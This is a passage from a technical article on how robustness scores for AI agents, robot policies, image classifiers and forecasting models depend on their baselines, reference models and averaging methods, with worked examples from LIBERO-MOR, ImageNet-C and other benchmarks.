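The denominator grew by two fifths, but the score barely changed. The weighted average above explains this if we replace leaked answers with faulty tasks. A task that agents never pass adds no successes with or without stress, so it doesn't affect the ratio. The agents did pass some of the faulty tasks, but if both leaderboards cover the same agents and runs, the success rate on the 24 excluded tasks was about 25%, and these tasks supplied only 27% of all unstressed successes. The score for the full set therefore already depended mostly on the verified tasks.

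Another reason is that the cap of 1 on each ratio left little room for improvement. On the verified tasks, 17 of the 39 ratios round to 1.00.

Impossible tasks change other robustness measures but not the retention ratio. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the 26 sound tasks unstressed and 60% under stress, and the other 24 tasks are impossible. Over all 50 tasks, its success rate falls from 41.6% to 31.2%. The retention ratio is 0.75 with or without the impossible tasks, but including them shrinks the difference from 20 points to 10.4 and the failure multiplier from 2 to 1.18. The retention ratio therefore has an advantage when nobody has audited the tasks.

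The advantage disappears if an agent can pass a task by doing nothing. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how benchmarks check agents' work, found 24 airline tasks in the successor τ²-bench whose reference solution makes no change to the database. These are different from the 24 faulty tasks. Correct runs and idle runs both pass the automatic check on these tasks, so an agent that breaks down completely under stress still passes them. Guessing creates the same problem, but here the floor is 100% on the affected tasks.

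Correcting an answer key can create such a task. In the $150 certificate example, the right solution is to look up the customer's details and send nothing, which leaves the database unchanged. Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version of the benchmark, and its maintainers followed with corrected task sets in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. A retention ratio "on τ-bench airline" may therefore refer to the original 50 tasks, a verified subset or a corrected set.

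### The zero-stress control

A baseline can also be wrong when every task is sound, because the stressed and unstressed runs may differ in more than the stress. For example, the code that adds noise to a camera image may also convert the image to another format, and the code that delays a robot's commands may also change how the simulator starts.

A zero-stress control can detect such side effects. The evaluator runs the tasks with the stress code active but its strength set to zero: noise of size zero, a delay of zero steps, an obstruction that covers none of the picture. Apart from chance, the success rate should equal the unstressed one. If $Z$ is the success rate in this control, the retention ratio splits into two factors:

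$$\frac{S}{B} = \frac{Z}{B} \times \frac{S}{Z}$$

The first factor is the effect of the procedure and the second is the effect of the stress itself.

LIBERO-MOR's results show why such a control would be useful. π0.5 succeeds in 97% of unstressed episodes. Its success rate is at most 76% under each of the 22 perturbations at their mildest severity, and between 70 and 76% under 14 of them, even though they affect different parts of the system. Under light JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 90, it is 74.5%. Chen and colleagues report no zero-stress run, so it is unclear how much of this initial drop the perturbations cause.

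Corrupting the robot's readings of its own position is close to a natural control. The mildest perturbation replaces a tenth of the readings with the previous one, and π0.5 succeeds in 69.5% of episodes. The strongest replaces all of them with zeros, and π0.5 succeeds in 70.5%. The model seems to make little use of the readings, so corrupting them should barely lower its success rate. Yet both rates are more than 26 points below the unstressed rate.

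Four other models with complete published results show a similar gap. The table below gives their best result at the mildest severity and recomputes the retention ratio with that result as a stand-in for the missing control:

| Model | Unstressed (%) | Light JPEG (%) | Best mild result (%) | Published ratio | Ratio to best mild result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 0.646 | 0.825 |
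| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 64.5 | 78.5 | 0.623 | 0.758 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 0.604 | 0.797 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.526 | 0.695 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 0.502 | 0.696 |

For π0.5, the published 0.646 would split into 0.784 for the procedure and 0.825 for the stress, so more than half of the reported loss would come from the procedure rather than the perturbations. GR00T-N1.7 would also overtake TBD-VLA. Both models got their best mild result with an added object in the scene. Without that test, their stand-in baselines fall to 68.5% and 71.5%, and their ratios rise to 0.838 and 0.832, slightly above π0.5's 0.825. The order of the top three therefore depends on a baseline that nobody has measured. The stand-in used here is crude, and the best of 22 noisy results tends to be somewhat too high.

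π0.5's results with added objects are also evidence against a procedural fault. It succeeds in 75.5% of episodes with one added object and 93% with five, the strongest severity of that test. A fault that lowered success in every stressed run should have lowered it here too. The models may be brittle, fitted so closely to the simulator's exact conditions that almost any change makes them fail more often, but that would not explain why more clutter helps, or why π0.5 performs about the same whether a tenth of its position readings are stale or all of them are missing.

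A control could catch a fault such as a time limit that cuts long tasks short in most stressed runs but not in unstressed ones. Ten of the 40 tasks come from LIBERO-Long, where the robot often has to do two jobs in a row. If the limit cut these tasks short, success could not go much above 75%, however mild the stress. This is only a hypothesis, since Chen and colleagues describe a limit of 220 steps and a common protocol for both kinds of run, but results by task group would test it. They also disclose that some stressed episodes of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT carry the identifier of an older episode list, but this can't fully explain the gap, which also appears in the other models.

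Running the control for one perturbation would mean repeating the 200 unstressed episodes with that perturbation set to zero, which adds 1.5% to the 13,400 episodes per model. Running it for all 22 perturbations would add about a third and show which of them, if any, have side effects.

### Effective robustness

The ratios so far compare a model's stressed result with its own unstressed one. Effective robustness compares the stressed result with what other models with the same unstressed performance usually achieve. Taori and colleagues proposed the measure in 2020 for image classifiers, and Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, set out its definition. The calculation has four steps:

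1. Test many models, from weak to strong, on an unstressed test and a shifted one.
2. Convert every accuracy $a$ to its log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. On this scale, the models' results on the two tests often lie close to a straight line.
3. Fit the line. For a model with unstressed accuracy $x$, it predicts a shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ with $\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x)) = w \operatorname{logit}(x) + b$, where $w$ is the slope and $b$ the intercept.
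4. Subtract this prediction from the model's actual shifted accuracy. The remainder, in percentage points, is its effective robustness.

Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1. It predicts stressed accuracies of 36%, 60% and 77% for models with unstressed accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90%. Three models with exactly these results have an effective robustness of 0, although their retention ratios are 0.59, 0.74 and 0.85. A model that falls from 80% to 65% has an effective robustness of about 5 points.

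With a slope of 1, the line predicts a constant log-odds change, as in the previous section. Fitting the line lets the evaluator estimate how loss depends on starting level from the data instead of assuming it. The line also accounts for any procedural mismatch that shifts all models by the same amount on the log-odds scale.

The measure needs many models to work well, and LIBERO-MOR has only seven. A line through their overall results has a slope of 0.43 and gives these values:

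| Model | Predicted under stress (%) | Actual (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 54.1 | 58.33 | +4.2 |
| TBD-VLA | 57.4 | 59.50 | +2.1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 56.2 | 57.38 | +1.2 |
| π0.5 | 61.7 | 62.68 | +1.0 |
| UniVLA | 39.0 | 39.68 | +0.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 51.6 | 48.64 | −2.9 |
| AVA-VLA | 56.2 | 49.67 | −6.5 |

π0.5 falls from first place by retention ratio to fourth, and UniVLA climbs from last to fifth. UniVLA's value says little, however. It is the only model that starts below 92%, so it pulls the line towards itself. If the other six models determine the line, UniVLA's effective robustness is +4.4 points. The choice of comparison models has become part of the baseline.

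In larger collections, most models lie near the line. According to Andreassen and colleagues, only a handful of 204 ImageNet classifiers in an earlier study had nonzero effective robustness. They then followed models trained on a large image collection through fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific test's data. Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning and then faded. On the newer version of ImageNet, it was gone by the end. Accuracy had kept rising on both the original and the new test, but it rose faster on the original, which served as the baseline.

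*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 language models, using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, as the baseline and 15 other sets of questions as shifted tests. At a given SQuAD score, models that answered from instructions or a few examples in the prompt did much better on the shifted tests than fully fine-tuned models. The best fine-tuned model scored over ten points higher on SQuAD than the best model that relied on examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the shifted tests.

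The model fine-tuned on SQuAD scored ten points higher on SQuAD, the one test whose training data it was trained on, and no worse on the other questions. That gain lowers its effective robustness, so one could say that fine-tuning on SQuAD makes models less robust, even though their performance on the other questions didn't drop.

### Two unstressed tests

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that this problem can reverse a conclusion. They compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos, using the newer version of ImageNet as the shifted test. With the original ImageNet test as the baseline, the YFCC models mostly looked more robust. The ImageNet models looked more robust when the baseline was instead a test built from held-out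 YFCC photos.

In both cases, the model scores lower on the unstressed test because that test is unlike its training data. The low score leads to a low prediction for the shifted test, which the model then beats. Retention ratios have the same weakness, since a low score on an unfamiliar baseline test makes the denominator small.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict the shifted accuracy from two unstressed tests at once, one for each source of training data. With $x$ and $y$ as a model's accuracies on the two tests, the line becomes a plane:

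$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b$$

Effective robustness is still the actual shifted accuracy minus the prediction. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two data sources. The apparent advantages mostly vanish:

| Models | Shifted test | One unstressed test (points) | Two unstressed tests (points) |
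|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10.2 | +3.91 | +0.56 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | −1.65 | −0.76 |
| Trained on YFCC | Average of four ImageNet variants | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| Trained on LAION | Average of four ImageNet variants | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The single baseline was CIFAR-10 in the first two rows and ImageNet in the last two. CIFAR-10.2 is a newer version of CIFAR-10, and LAION is another collection of captioned images.

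Shi and colleagues found that adding a second predictor usually improved predictions even for models that had played no part in the fit. This check matters because a second predictor always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, and so shrinks the remainders. Publicly released models trained on LAION scored 38.9 points higher on a set of sketches than their ImageNet accuracy predicted, but 1.3 points lower than both tests together predicted. For LAION models fine-tuned on ImageNet, however, adding the second test raised the average prediction error on the sketches from 4.8 to 7.5 points. A method that blends a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning kept an average advantage of 4.7 points for LAION models even with both tests as the baseline, although Shi and colleagues caution that it is unclear what counts as the training data of such a blend.

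There is also a disagreement about what robustness means. The LAION models recognise far more sketches than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, so someone who needs to classify sketches should prefer them. Effective robustness calculated with two unstressed tests attributes this advantage to the training data and measures only the gain beyond it. This comparison is right for a researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes models more robust, but it can hide a difference that matters to a user.

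The method also requires the evaluator to know each model's training data, which rules out models whose data is private. It doesn't suit every stress test either, because some image corruptions don't produce a straight line. Shi and colleagues suggest using it only where a line fits well enough.

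## Dividing by a reference model's performance

With a reference baseline, the ratio compares how two systems perform under stress but does not measure how much performance either lost. In LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT fails 51.36% of the stressed episodes and AVA-VLA fails 50.33%. With OpenVLA-OFT as the reference, AVA-VLA scores 50.33/51.36 = 0.98, slightly better than the reference, even though OpenVLA-OFT has the higher retention ratio (0.526 against 0.523).

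This example uses one reference value for the whole suite. Many benchmarks use a separate value for each stress test, and those values determine how much each test counts.

### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the best-known score of this kind, the mean corruption error (mCE). They tested image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. It has 15 types of corruption, each at five severities. Their reference model was AlexNet, a network from 2012 that newer classifiers had long since overtaken. The calculation has three steps:

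1. Run the tested model $f$ on each corruption $c$ at each severity $s$, and record its error rate $E^f_{s,c}$.
2. For each corruption, add up the model's five error rates and divide by the sum of AlexNet's five. The result is the corruption error, $\text{CE}_c$.
3. Take the mean of the 15 corruption errors.

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} \qquad\qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

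Papers usually multiply the ratio by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a deeper network, misclassifies about 71% of images with Gaussian noise, while AlexNet misclassifies 88.6%, so ResNet-50's corruption error on that noise is 80. Its mean corruption error (mCE), the average across corruption types, is 76.7.

An mCE is easy to mistake for an error rate. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reported a record mCE of 22% for a model that misclassified 17.1% of the corrupted images.

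Since mCE doesn't separate a model's losses from its starting level, Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second score, the relative mCE. It subtracts each model's clean error first, so that only the errors added by the corruption remain:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

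The relative mCE is the mean of these 15 values. The paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, but its results fit only if the clean error is subtracted at every severity. This score uses both kinds of baseline, since it subtracts the model's own clean error and divides by the reference model's loss.

### The weights hidden in the reference

A point of error on corruption $c$ adds $1/(15 B_c)$ to the mCE, where $B_c$ is AlexNet's average error on that corruption. The mCE weights all 15 normalized corruption errors equally, but a point of error counts for more where AlexNet made fewer errors. The table lists AlexNet's published error on each corruption and the share of the total weight that a point of error there receives. If AlexNet's error were the same on every corruption, each share would be 6.7%.

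| Corruption | AlexNet's error (%) | Weight in mCE (%) | AlexNet's loss (points) | Weight in relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 5.6 | 48.8 | 4.2 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 5.8 | 45.9 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 5.8 | 45.1 | 4.5 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 5.9 | 43.2 | 4.7 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 6.0 | 41.8 | 4.9 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 6.2 | 39.2 | 5.2 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 6.2 | 39.1 | 5.2 |
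| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 6.3 | 38.5 | 5.3 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 6.3 | 38.4 | 5.3 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 6.5 | 36.3 | 5.6 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 6.6 | 35.1 | 5.8 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 7.2 | 28.3 | 7.2 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 8.0 | 21.1 | 9.7 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 8.5 | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 9.1 | 13.0 | 15.7 |

The mCE divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error, which is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise. One point of error on brightness therefore counts 92.3/56.5 = 1.63 times as much as one on impulse noise. In the relative mCE, AlexNet's clean error of 43.5% is subtracted from each denominator. This shrinks the smaller denominators proportionally more, so the factor grows to 48.8/13.0 = 3.75.

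Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) gives the same reason, that each corruption should contribute about equally to the total. The division worked fairly well for the networks of the time. ResNet-50's error on impulse noise is about 2.4 times its error on brightness, and dividing by AlexNet's errors reduces that ratio to about 1.5.

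Dividing by AlexNet's errors works less well for models whose weaknesses differ from AlexNet's. The record model of Rusak and colleagues was a large network, EfficientNet-L2, that adapted to the corrupted images without seeing their labels. It misclassified 17.0% of images with impulse noise and 13.6% of images with altered brightness. After division, these become 18 and 24, so brightness contributes more to the model's score than impulse noise, even though the model makes fewer errors on it. The largest contribution, 30, comes from elastic distortion, one of the corruptions that AlexNet handled best.

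### Does any baseline do?

Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", even one with an error rate of 100% on everything, which turns the mCE into the plain average error. This is true if the aim is just to get a usable summary number. The choice can still decide which of two models wins, as two invented models show:

| | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Mean with AlexNet as reference | Mean with a flat 100% |
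|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P's error (%) | 80 | 30 | 0.717 | 0.55 |
| Model Q's error (%) | 70 | 38 | 0.731 | 0.54 |

P scores better than Q when the denominators are AlexNet's error rates, but worse when every denominator is 100%. Q's error rate is 10 points lower than P's on noise and 8 points higher on brightness, so P wins whenever the reference model's error rate on noise is more than 10/8 = 1.25 times its error rate on brightness. That ratio is 1.57 for AlexNet and about 2.2 for ResNet-50, so using ResNet-50 as the reference would widen P's lead, with scores of 1.03 for P and 1.08 for Q.

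Such a reversal cannot happen if one model makes fewer errors than the other on every corruption, because that model then scores better with any reference. It also cannot happen if the errors of the two reference models differ by the same factor on every corruption, because switching references then rescales all scores equally. Using a geometric mean would also prevent it, as the next section explains.

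Hendrycks and Dietterich list the corruption errors of seven networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Converting these back to error rates and dividing by a flat 100%, or by ResNet-50's errors, leaves the order of all seven unchanged. Any two of these networks differ by at least three points of mCE, and the better one is usually better on most corruptions. The choice of reference is more likely to change the order when researchers compare versions of one model that are close overall but have different strengths, such as one trained on noisy images and one trained on blurred ones.

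### When the two scores disagree

VGG-11, a network from 2014, beats AlexNet on mCE with 93.5 but does worse than AlexNet on relative mCE, with 123.3. The next table shows why. The average errors and the retention ratios are recalculated from the published corruption errors:

| Network | Clean error (%) | Average error under corruption (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
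| AlexNet | 43.5 | 78.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.37 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 82.1 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 0.31 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 73.8 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 61.0 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 0.51 |

VGG-11's error rate is 12.5 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images. Corruption raises VGG-11's error rate by 42.8 points and AlexNet's by 35.4, which narrows the gap to about 5 points. VGG-11 is still the better choice for classifying corrupted images.

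ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105 is slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich base their main conclusion on results like this, inferring that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". They argue that most of the improvement in mCE came from higher accuracy in general.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's conclusion that robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50 depends on how the loss of accuracy is measured. ResNet-50 lost about 37 points and AlexNet about 35, but ResNet-50 started with far higher accuracy. It kept 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet kept 37%, so robustness improved a great deal by the retention ratio. The change in log-odds is about −1.6 for both networks, which supports the original conclusion.

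Both scores can also improve when clean accuracy does not. DenseNet-121 has a higher error rate than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7) and a lower relative mCE (92.8 against 105.0). Its greater accuracy on corrupted images therefore can't be a by-product of clean accuracy.

### Small denominators

The relative mCE is fragile where the reference model loses little accuracy. AlexNet, the reference model, loses only 17.2 points to JPEG compression. SqueezeNet, a network built to have few parameters, loses about 39.5 points and so gets a relative corruption error of 229. On Gaussian noise, SqueezeNet loses more, about 53 points, but scores only 118 because AlexNet loses 45.1 points.

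Without JPEG compression, SqueezeNet's relative mCE would fall from about 118 to about 110, while its mCE would fall only from about 104 to 102. SqueezeNet is weak on compressed images, and a benchmark should show that, but this one corruption out of 15 accounts for nearly half of its gap to AlexNet on relative mCE.

A small denominator magnifies differences between the two models, so it causes little distortion when their losses are similar. AlexNet loses even less to brightness, 13.0 points, but SqueezeNet loses about the same and scores 101. Each extra point of loss raises the relative corruption error by 7.7 on brightness, 5.8 on JPEG and 2.0 on impulse noise. A small denominator also magnifies measurement errors, so an inaccurate result affects the score more on an easy corruption than on a hard one.

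If the reference model lost no accuracy under a corruption, the ratio would be undefined. If its accuracy rose slightly, as can happen by chance when the corruption is very mild, the ratio would be negative for every model that lost accuracy. The plain mCE is less prone to these problems because even a good reference model makes some errors on corrupted images. Its denominators would still become small if a benchmark replaced AlexNet with a very accurate network.

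### References after AlexNet

AlexNet can only serve as a reference for image classification, so benchmarks for other tasks use other models. Robo3D, the benchmark for laser scans by Kong and colleagues, uses CenterPoint for finding objects and MinkUNet for labelling each point in a scan. Among related benchmarks, RoboBEV uses DETR3D, which locates objects in three dimensions from a car's cameras, and RoboDepth uses MonoDepth2, which estimates distances from a single image.

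All of these scores are called mCE, but a score of 100 means as many errors as CenterPoint on one benchmark and as many as MonoDepth2 on another. An 85 on one benchmark and a 95 on another therefore don't show which task has the more robust models. Even within one benchmark, the reference can differ between groups of models. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tested two types of network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and compared each with its own reference, a version of the same type with only basic training. Their method, which adds noise to random patches of the training images, scored 0.797 with one type and 0.713 with the other. The second type improved more in proportion to its reference, but the scores don't show which network makes fewer errors.

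The more recent benchmarks in the earlier sections, such as LIBERO-MOR and AgentPerturb, compare each model with its own baseline instead, so they don't need an agreed reference model. Agreeing on one would be difficult for software agents and robots because new systems replace old ones so quickly.

### A trivial predictor as the reference

A reference doesn't have to be a trained model. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, present MuViS-C, a benchmark for models that estimate quantities that are hard to measure, such as the temperature of a racing tyre, from other sensor readings. The benchmark simulates ten kinds of sensor failure at 20 severities, in one sensor channel at a time. One of its scores, the normalised performance under corruption (nPC), divides a model's average error by that of a predictor that ignores the sensors and always answers with the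 average of the training data:

$$\text{nPC} = \frac{\text{average error with failing sensors}}{\text{error of the trivial predictor}}$$

The errors are root mean squared errors, which are in the same units as the predicted quantity and give extra weight to large errors. An nPC of 1 means that, on average, the model is no better than the trivial predictor, and above 1 an operator would do better to ignore the model. A comparison with AlexNet doesn't have this practical meaning.

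Brandt and colleagues also report an own-baseline ratio, the relative performance under corruption (rPC), which divides the same average error by the model's error with working sensors. The two are linked by a simple formula:

$$\text{rPC} = \text{nPC} \times \frac{\text{error of the trivial predictor}}{\text{model's error with working sensors}}$$

The last factor shows how many times larger the model's error could become before the model is useless. Suppose that always guessing the average heart rate gives an error of 20 beats per minute, and two models estimate heart rate from a wristband:

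| | Error, working sensors | Error, failing sensors | rPC | Room for loss | nPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

Model B is more robust by rPC, because its error grows by only a quarter while model A's doubles, but model A is better by nPC, because its estimates are still closer to the truth when sensors fail. Dividing rPC by nPC also gives the room for loss.

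The trivial predictor ignores the sensors, so its error is the same for all failures and severities. Within one dataset, nPC therefore ranks models in the same order as their average errors, without the hidden weights of mCE. Brandt and colleagues chose a constant denominator so that the score would preserve differences in difficulty between failures. It counts each unit of error equally, which is also a choice of weights, though one that is easier to see, and it lets the failures that cause the largest errors dominate the average.

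A low nPC also requires a task where good predictions are possible. If the best available model has an error of 18 with working sensors and the trivial predictor has an error of 20, the model's nPC is 0.9 even if sensor failures don't increase its error. Differences in nPC between datasets therefore reflect task difficulty as well as robustness.

For image classifiers, the counterpart of the trivial predictor is a random guesser. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it is wrong 99.9% of the time on every corruption, so using it as the reference is almost the same as using the flat 100%. Replacing AlexNet with this guesser would put model Q ahead of model P.

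### Reference values from another pipeline

Researchers who report an mCE rarely run AlexNet themselves. They copy its published errors, which saves work but assumes they prepare and test images as the original study did. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, note that different papers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. They took their AlexNet values and their version of the data from the same earlier paper so the two would match, and they also report the plain average error.

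If the tested model and the reference model are run in different pipelines, the difference between the pipelines affects the tested model's score. Suppose a new way of resizing images lowers every network's error by 5%, including AlexNet's. A model with an mCE of 76 would then score 72.2 with the old AlexNet values, although it hasn't improved relative to AlexNet. Running AlexNet again in the new pipeline would bring the score back to 76. An own-baseline ratio is less affected because evaluators normally measure its numerator and denominator in the same pipeline.

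Differences between implementations can be as large as the effects researchers want to measure. Rusak and colleagues tested a reimplementation of EfficientNet-L2, before any adaptation, and got an mCE of 28.9 instead of the 28.3 its developers reported. They attribute the gap to minor differences in how the two versions process images. They list AlexNet's errors to six decimal places, such as 0.564592 for brightness, but that precision helps little when image processing alone can change the score by 0.6.

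The test images can differ too. Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a noisy image also has some compression damage. Lopes and colleagues therefore report two scores. The "original mCE" uses the released files, all 15 corruptions and AlexNet as the reference. Their plain "mCE" uses 12 corruptions without the extra compression, and their own ResNet-50 as the reference. That ResNet-50 scores 0.753 on the original mCE and, by definition, 1.00 on the plain mCE.

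The two scores disagree about label smoothing, a training technique that makes a model less confident in its answers. Adding it to their noise-patch method changed the results as follows:

| Score | Without label smoothing | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original mCE | 0.714 | 0.720 |
| Original mCE, noise excluded | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| mCE, no extra compression | 0.872 | 0.868 |
| mCE, no extra compression, noise excluded | 0.969 | 0.966 |

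Label smoothing makes the original mCE worse and the other mCE better. The data, the corruptions and the reference all changed together, so the reference isn't necessarily the cause of this reversal. The two scores agree when the noise corruptions are excluded, so the disagreement comes from noise. AlexNet's errors on the three types of noise are nearly equal, as are ResNet-50's, so neither reference gives one type of noise much more weight than another. Compression of the noisy images is a more likely cause.

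Readers can trace such a reversal only if the paper breaks down its score. The most useful breakdown is a table of the tested model's and the reference's raw error rates on each corruption, all measured with the same pipeline. Readers can then replace AlexNet with another reference and see whether the ranking changes.

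## Averaging the ratios into one number

Evaluators who agree on every ratio in a breakdown can still publish different scores, because one may average before dividing and another after, and they may use different kinds of mean.

### Dividing before or after averaging

Suppose a robot completes 90 of 100 kitchen tasks and 10 of 100 workshop tasks without stress. Under stress, it completes 45 and 10. The retention ratios are 0.50 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.75. If the evaluator instead divides total successes under stress by total successes without stress, the score is 55/100 = 0.55.

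A short rearrangement shows where the difference comes from. With $S_k$ as the stressed and $B_k$ as the unstressed result on test $k$:

$$\frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k B_k} = \sum_k \frac{B_k}{\sum_j B_j} \cdot \frac{S_k}{B_k}$$

Averaging the success rates before dividing weights each ratio by its baseline, so the kitchen tasks get nine tenths of the weight. The result, 0.55, is the share of successes the owner would still see under stress if both kinds of task came up equally often. The mean of the ratios, 0.75, weights both kinds equally, although the workshop ratio is based on only ten successes without stress. In LIBERO-MOR, both orders of calculation give the same result because all tests share one denominator.

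Averaging the error ratios can give a different result from dividing by the average error, even when the baseline is shared. Suppose a forecasting model has an error of 1 on clean data and errors of 1, 1 and 10 under three stresses. Dividing the clean error by each stressed error gives 1, 1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.70. Dividing the clean error by the mean stressed error gives 1/4 = 0.25.

The first score barely changes with the size of the worst error. If the third error were 1,000 instead of 10, the mean of the ratios would fall only from 0.70 to 0.67, while the second score would fall from 0.25 to 0.003. A ratio with the stressed error in the denominator can't go below 0, so one very large error can remove at most that test's share of the score.

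### A score that multiplies

The 2025 forecasting benchmark by Windmann and colleagues puts the stressed error in the denominator and then deals with disasters in another way. It calculates its robustness score in three steps:

1. For each window of sensor readings and each severity, divide the clean squared error by the disturbed squared error. A tiny constant added to both prevents division by zero.
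2. Average these ratios over all windows and over severities from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. This gives one score per disturbance, such as drift or missing data.
3. Multiply the scores of all disturbances.

Windmann and colleagues multiply the ratios so that the score reflects both a complete failure in one scenario and gradual losses in the others. An average might dilute the complete failure, while the minimum could ignore the gradual losses.

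If the three errors in the example come from three severities of one disturbance, the score is the mean of their ratios, 0.70. If they come from three separate disturbances, it is the product, 0.10. The relative performance under corruption (rPC) of Brandt and colleagues, which divides the mean stressed error by the clean error, is 4 in either case, and its reciprocal is 0.25. Their main text calls rPC the reciprocal of Windmann and colleagues' score, but as their appendix specifies, this holds only for the ratio for a single combination of failure, sensor channel and severity. Both ratios must also use the same error measure. Brandt and colleagues use root mean squared error and the older benchmark uses squared error, so when the root mean squared error doubles, the ratio is 1/2 by their measure and 1/4 by the older one.

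A product also shrinks as the number of disturbances grows. A model that scores 0.95 on every disturbance gets 0.66 with eight disturbances, 0.60 with ten and 0.36 with twenty. The benchmark has ten, but two of them affect only discrete signals, so only eight can lower a model's score on a dataset without such signals.

Multiplying the ratios makes the published gaps between models look larger than they are for any one disturbance. LSTM, a network with a memory for earlier inputs, has the highest robustness score at 0.64. DLinear, a simple linear model, has the lowest at 0.28, despite having the lowest error on clean test data (0.26 against 0.50 for LSTM). If all ten disturbances contributed equally, these scores would correspond to ratios of about 0.96 and 0.88 per disturbance. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages over six datasets, but Windmann and colleagues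 also describe the differences between models on single disturbances as relatively modest.

The group's 2026 benchmark no longer multiplies. There, Windmann and colleagues score each model by its worst fault instead.

### Geometric means and the choice of reference

Taking the tenth root of a product of ten ratios removes the effect of the suite's size and gives the geometric mean. In the 1980s, computer scientists argued over using this mean to summarize a computer's speed on several programs. They often divided each running time by that of a reference computer, then averaged the results. Fleming and Wallace objected in a 1986 article that the arithmetic mean of such ratios depends on the choice of reference computer, and recommended the geometric mean instead.

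An example from Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, illustrates the problem well. The first two rows and the total are Smith's, and the rows between them add the ratios:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Mean ratio, Computer 1 as reference | 1.00 | 5.05 | 10.01 |
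| Mean ratio, Computer 2 as reference | 5.05 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Mean ratio, Computer 3 as reference | 25.03 | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean (seconds) | 31.6 | 31.6 | 20.0 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |

A lower score means a faster computer, and each of the three computers ranks first when it is the reference. A manufacturer could therefore make any of them look fastest by choosing the reference.

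The geometric mean of $N$ numbers is the $N$th root of their product. The root of a quotient is the quotient of the roots, so the baselines separate from the results:

$$\left(\prod_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{B_k}\right)^{1/N} = \frac{\left(\prod_k S_k\right)^{1/N}}{\left(\prod_k B_k\right)^{1/N}}$$

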